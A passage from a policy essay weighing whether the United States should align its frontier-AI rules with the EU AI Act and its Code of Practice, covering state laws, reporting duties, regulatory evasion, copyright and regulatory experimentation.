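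The content of the laws fits this account fairly well. The state laws don't include the 10^25 threshold or mention manipulation or fundamental rights, as one would expect if the states had simply copied Brussels. The laws and the Code mostly overlap on practices that leading companies had already agreed to, such as writing a safety framework. SB 1047 would have gone further than the EU by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

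But coevolution doesn't rule out European influence. Newsom signed SB 53 two months after the Commission published the Code, and Lehane had already told him that the Code created requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". CSIS also has an interest in reassuring American readers that they would not be importing EU rules, since its report argues for a federal law based on state laws. The report's lead author, Laura Caroli, now advises the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament. Still, the history makes it hard to dismiss safety frameworks or incident reports as foreign ideas.

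### What the U.S. government would gain

Smith and colleagues listed duplicate filing as an option, noting that it could give the United States "the same level of visibility" into its companies' products as the EU has. It does seem odd that an official in Brussels can demand documents about a Californian model that an official in Washington can't. But CAISI tests models before release under its agreements with developers, and the AI Office may not see those results. The EU's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Office can't learn everything it has a right to know.

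The better argument for alignment is that a developer can end a voluntary agreement with CAISI but can't end its duties to the AI Office while it sells in Europe. This supports making reporting mandatory in the United States. It supports using the European format only because developers have already written their reports in it.

Opponents reply that more reports mean more ways for secrets to leak. Google's fear that EU requirements would expose trade secrets is reasonable, but an American reporting duty would not send the AI Office anything new. Developers already report to the Office, and they would send the extra copy to their own government. The objection is much stronger against joint testing or exchanges between governments, where American officials might pass on classified findings that the EU would otherwise never see. Congress could adopt the reporting duty without the exchanges.

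When the EU makes developers test their models, Americans get part of the benefit without a U.S. rule. For example, if the AI Office makes a company fix a safeguard against biological weapons, the fix may well protect people in the United States too. The United States could rely on this and save the cost of regulating.

Relying on EU rules alone would leave American safety dependent on decisions in Brussels. The AI Office can remove a dangerous model from the European market, but the developer could keep selling it in the United States. The EU might also relax its rules, perhaps in return for lower tariffs. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into EU technology rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They were targeting the laws on digital markets and online platforms, but a similar campaign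 against the AI Act is plausible. A developer that never sells in Europe would also have no duties under EU rules.

### Influence and evasion

Smith and colleagues also expected cooperation to give the United States a chance to lead the new science of evaluating models. Some evidence suggests that Americans can shape European rules without adopting them. Chatham House reports that American companies took part in drafting the Code, and that some civil society groups accused its architects and the AI Office of giving the companies privileged access. International recommendations that the EU supports also draw on NIST's guidance.

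European negotiators took notice of Biden's compute threshold even though it didn't match the EU's, which suggests that the United States can get their attention without matching EU rules. A government with a working system for testing and reporting has results to offer in negotiations, while one that only advises has less to offer. This favours some American regulation and a lot of technical cooperation, but gives little reason to copy the EU's duties word for word.

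Alignment would make the rules harder to evade. Meta could withhold a model from the EU because it had other places to release it. If the United States had the same rules, a developer that wanted to avoid them would have to give up both markets, and few would. This applies only to duties that depend on selling a model, so models that a company uses only in-house would escape unless the American law covered them, as California's does.

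Identical rules can also share a loophole. If the United States and the EU both set their threshold at 10^25 FLOP and neither could designate smaller models, a developer could train a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and avoid the upper-tier duties in both jurisdictions. Different rules are more burdensome for companies, but it is harder to avoid both.

Competition with China is used to argue both for and against alignment. Nagrath warns that American firms will bear the cost of the Act while Chinese firms, whose chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, spend their money on innovation and expand in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Lehane argued for alignment on the grounds that inconsistent standards burden American companies and help their Chinese competitors. Both concerns depend on how much the rules slow developers down. If the main effect is a second filing, it seems unlikely to decide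 a race in which companies spend billions every month, but the concern would be serious if the rules held up each release for weeks.

### Breadth, speed and European choices

Critics inside Europe also think the Act goes too far. Mario Draghi counted it among the "onerous" barriers to innovation in his 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness, and in July 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause. These criticisms cover the whole Act, including its rules for high-risk products, which the EU has since delayed. They are therefore weaker evidence against the duties for frontier models, which the EU left in place.

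It is also hard to attribute Europe's weak position in AI to the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* summarises a German Marshall Fund account of a study tour by American state lawmakers. It lists fragmented capital markets, energy costs, access to compute and difficulty keeping talent among Europe's problems, and notes that many of the Act's provisions had not yet taken effect. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, but the point about timing is sound. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study that links slower releases of language models to privacy law rather than the Act. Future rules can still deter investors, so the Act may have had some effect before it applied, but nobody seems to have separated that effect from the others.

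The objection that alignment would import European political choices is strongest on copyright. The EU lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, while American courts decide the same question under fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge compared training a model on books to a person reading and learning from them. He held that the training was fair use but did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. If Congress copied the EU's copyright duty into a safety law, it would settle one of the industry's most expensive disputes as a side effect.

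Congress can avoid this by choosing which duties to match. It can also avoid importing later amendments by writing the text it wants into the statute instead of referring to the EU rules in force at the time. Some drift between the two texts is probably worth accepting for a country that wants to keep control of its own law.

### Aligning on catastrophic risks only

One compromise is to match the EU on little beyond weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the state laws already cover. This would fit the administration's stated interest in national security and avoid the subjects on which American and European law differ most.

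Some critics would find this too little. CSIS calls the measures that everyone accepts a "minimum common denominator" and doubts they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe even if they were law. It cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which warned that sophisticated attackers can often get past current safeguards. Others will object that a biased model that loses someone a job, or a manipulative one that sways their vote, harms them as surely as a cyberattack would. Congress could protect these people through employment or election law, but those laws would have to be passed or enforced separately.

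In 2025 OpenAI proposed another compromise, under which California would treat a developer as compliant if it signed the Code. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, objected that the Code treats public disclosure as largely optional, whereas SB 53 requires it, so the public would have lost that guarantee. A signature also shows only that a company has promised to do the work. A state could fix both problems by accepting tests and reports done under the Code as evidence, still requiring publication, and withdrawing compliant status from a company that broke its commitments.

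### Letting the two systems compete

The United States could also wait and see which rules work. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the AI Act will become the global standard with "experimentalist governance", in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from one another. American states have long tried different approaches and learned from one another in this way. In frontier AI, they have tried and dropped several ideas that the EU never seriously considered.

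Waiting has advantages while the science of evaluation is so young. Congress would avoid copying the EU's model reports if they turn out to be long and useless, and it would have a much better case for requiring them if the AI Office uses them to find dangerous models.

Comparing safety in the EU and the United States would not show which rules work better, because the same few companies sell the same models in both. If an EU test makes a model safer, it is safer in America too. Catastrophes are also so rare that a decade without one would give Congress almost no evidence about which rules to choose. Suppose better rules cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%.

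The narrower effects of these rules are easier to compare. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, while the EU relies on outside evaluators and California requires neither. Within a year or two, auditors in Illinois might find that developers often break frameworks they publicly claim to follow, which would be good evidence for audits. Officials could also measure how often developers changed a release because of an outside test, or how quickly they reported a theft of model weights.

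Even this requires some alignment, because the regulators would need to count the same things. If California records a theft of model weights only when someone is hurt and the EU's AI Office records every theft, the same five thefts could be reported as none in California and five in the EU.
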